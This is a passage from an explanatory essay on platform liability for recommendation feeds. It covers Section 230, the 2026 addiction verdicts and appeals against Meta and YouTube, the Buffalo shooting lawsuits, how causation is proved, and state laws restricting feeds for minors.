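- A teenager loses sleep because of autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications at two in the morning. Dog videos might keep them awake just as well, so the complaint is about design.
- The shopkeeper loses customers because of false accusations. With dog videos there would be no harm, so the complaint is about content.
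- A teenager sees 120 videos about sadness a day. With dog videos there would be no harm here either, but no single sad video did the damage.

The test treats the 120 sad videos as content, like the accusations, which seems wrong. Under Section 230, the shopkeeper can still sue the people who wrote the lies. But none of the people who made the sad videos chose to show 120 of them to one teenager. If the company isn't responsible for the sequence, nobody is, and the law creates this responsibility gap, not the unpredictability of the software.

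A defender of editorial judgement could reply that newspapers also choose the order of their stories, and that an adult usually can't sue a newspaper for printing too much sad news. This argument has some force for adults, but it is weaker when the viewer is a child and the company has records of what that child watches every night.

### The addictive-design trials

In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta asked the judge to throw out the $6 million verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves.

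Meta is right that nobody would scroll through an empty feed, but that isn't enough for immunity under Section 230. If it were, immunity would cover almost anything a platform does, including sending notifications at night. Even the Fourth Circuit, in its ruling for Meta, noted that immunity requires more than that the harm wouldn't have happened without publishing.

The judge let the verdict stand (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed within days (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026), so a higher court could still rule that Section 230 bars the claim.

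Meta also tried to stop a much larger group of about 2,400 lawsuits in federal court. In the California v. Meta ruling mentioned earlier, issued on 10 August, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states) let them proceed without deciding whether Section 230 defeats them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). The judges held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not a right to avoid being sued.

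Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, objects that the law's main benefit was to end bad cases as early as possible. Losing that benefit is a serious problem for small services, as Cope warned. But early dismissal also limits accountability, because a company that wins at the start never has to hand over documents or answer questions under oath. The internal Meta figures on how few people change a default setting, for example, became public through a lawsuit.

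The sums at stake vary widely. If Meta paid the whole $6 million award, it would be paying the equivalent of about 16 minutes of its 2025 revenue. If all 2,400 federal cases ended in the same award, which is unlikely because the cases differ, the total would be $14.4 billion, or about 7% of that revenue. Four states whose trial against Meta was due to begin on 18 August were demanding $1.4 trillion, about seven times its 2025 revenue.

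### Proving that a ranking caused harm

Even without Section 230, plaintiffs would have to prove causation. In May 2022, Payton Gendron killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives sued several companies for designing platforms that encouraged compulsive use and helped to radicalise him. In July 2025, an intermediate court dismissed the cases by three votes to two under both Section 230 and the First Amendment, as the law professor Eric Goldman explains in *Social Media Services Aren’t Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*.

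New York's highest court upheld the dismissal on 23 November 2026, by four votes to three, but for different reasons. The majority held that the murders were not a natural and foreseeable result of how Meta, Alphabet and Reddit had designed their platforms, and that Gendron's own extraordinary actions had broken the causal chain. It didn't rely on Section 230 for these three companies. The claims against Discord, Twitch and 4chan failed because the complaints didn't identify any addictive features on those services.

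Peltz (2026) reports in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* that the three dissenters wanted the case to go forward. They noted that Gendron had called himself an online "addict" in his diary.

The ruling may do little to help companies in ordinary addiction cases. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, points to a footnote that limits the ruling to cases where the platform allegedly harmed the shooter and the shooter harmed the plaintiffs. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, agreed with the dissenters that the families had adequately alleged a wrongful design. She had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design to young users' mental health.

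Causation is still difficult to prove in those cases, because many teenagers become depressed for reasons other than a feed. Suppose 4,000 teenage users would develop a disorder anyway, and a ranking feature raises the number to 6,000. The company has harmed 2,000 people, but if nothing else distinguishes the 6,000, the chance that the feature caused any one person's disorder is only a third. American civil courts generally require a plaintiff to show that causation is more likely than not, so all 6,000 could lose. If the feature raised the number to 9,000 instead, the chance would be 5 in 9, and all 9,000 could win, including the 4,000 who would have become ill anyway.

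Real plaintiffs can offer evidence about themselves, such as records of what they watched and when their symptoms began. Experiments with a control group, like TikTok's, could supply the overall rates, but the companies hold most of that information.

The European approach avoids part of this problem. To fine TikTok, the Commission has to show that the company failed to assess or reduce a risk, but it doesn't have to identify which teenagers became ill as a result. But a fine doesn't compensate any of them. Lawsuits can compensate the people harmed, and a state that sues on behalf of its residents can sometimes rely on statistics, as a regulator does.

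### Restricting feeds for minors

Several states have tried to prevent the harm instead of waiting for people to sue. California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" unless a parent consents. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, explains that the term covers almost any recommender with some personalisation, and that the law also limits children to an hour a day on such feeds by default.

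The Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked the law in 2025 (JD Supra's *Social Links*). In August 2026, however, a federal judge in San Jose denied a request by Meta, Google and TikTok to block it. According to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judge held that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not the company's speech. In effect, the ruling answers the question that *Moody* left open. Later that month the judge again refused to stop the law (Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*).

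X gives replies heavy weight, and its feed doesn't match users' values, which suggests that these feeds don't accurately mirror their users. But this distortion doesn't prove that X is expressing a message, because a company can shape a feed heavily just to keep people scrolling.

If judges took the mirror literally, it would also help companies in injury cases, since nobody blames a mirror for what it reflects. Both sides change their descriptions of ranking to suit the case:

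| Kind of case | What companies argue | What their opponents argue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A state restricts personalised feeds | The ranking is our own expression | The ranking only reflects what users do |
| An injured person sues | The harm comes from what other people posted | The ranking is the company's own act |

A company could argue, without contradicting itself, that it has a right to arrange other people's speech and that Congress has protected it from liability for doing so. It would also be consistent for its opponents to argue that ranking is the company's conduct but not its speech. The idea that ranking only reflects what users want doesn't fit well with either position.

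The free speech objection to SB 976 concerns teenagers' rights as well as the companies'. In *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) sets out the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the law prevents young people from receiving lawful speech from other users. A teenager whose parents refuse consent could still search for a support group, but the recommender couldn't suggest one they had never heard of. The law may also affect adults, as Masnick expects California's attorney general to be able to require intrusive age checks.

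New York's SAFE for Kids Act similarly gives parents a say over their children's personalised feeds and overnight notifications. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, has asked a federal judge to block the Act's rules, which are due to take effect on 25 January 2027 (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January*, 2026). It has also sued over a Vermont law on children's use of online services (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*) and a separate New York law that requires warning labels about addictive features (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*).

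### Lawful posts and injured people

The best practical argument against liability is that companies would suppress lawful posts to avoid lawsuits. Suppose a company earns $5 from showing a post widely and estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that the post will lead to a $6 million judgment. The expected cost is $60, so the company would demote the post, even though it would almost certainly have done no harm. The post might be advice from someone recovering from an eating disorder, or a local news report about unsafe drinking water if the factory responsible has threatened to sue. People who would have benefited from the post have no claim against the company for hiding it.

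This argument applies mainly to liability for content. If a company stops sending notifications at night or turns off autoplay for children, every post remains available. Liability for the 120 sad videos falls between these two cases. The company could spread the videos out without removing any, but it would have to classify videos by subject and would sometimes hide helpful ones.

Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) opposes any exception for recommendations. Equal treatment would protect the recovery advice and the water report, but it would leave Nylah's mother with no claim over the recommendation, however much TikTok knew. Limiting liability to design, or to dangers a company knew about, seems to be a better compromise between protecting speech and compensating injured people, though companies and injured people would fight over the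 limits.

In November 2025, Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly proposed a rule of this kind in the Algorithm Accountability Act. It would require large social media companies to take reasonable care to prevent their recommenders from causing foreseeable injury or death, and would let injured people sue companies that fail to do so. The Buffalo families would probably still have to persuade a court that the murders were foreseeable. The shopkeeper, who lost customers but suffered no physical injury, could not sue under it.
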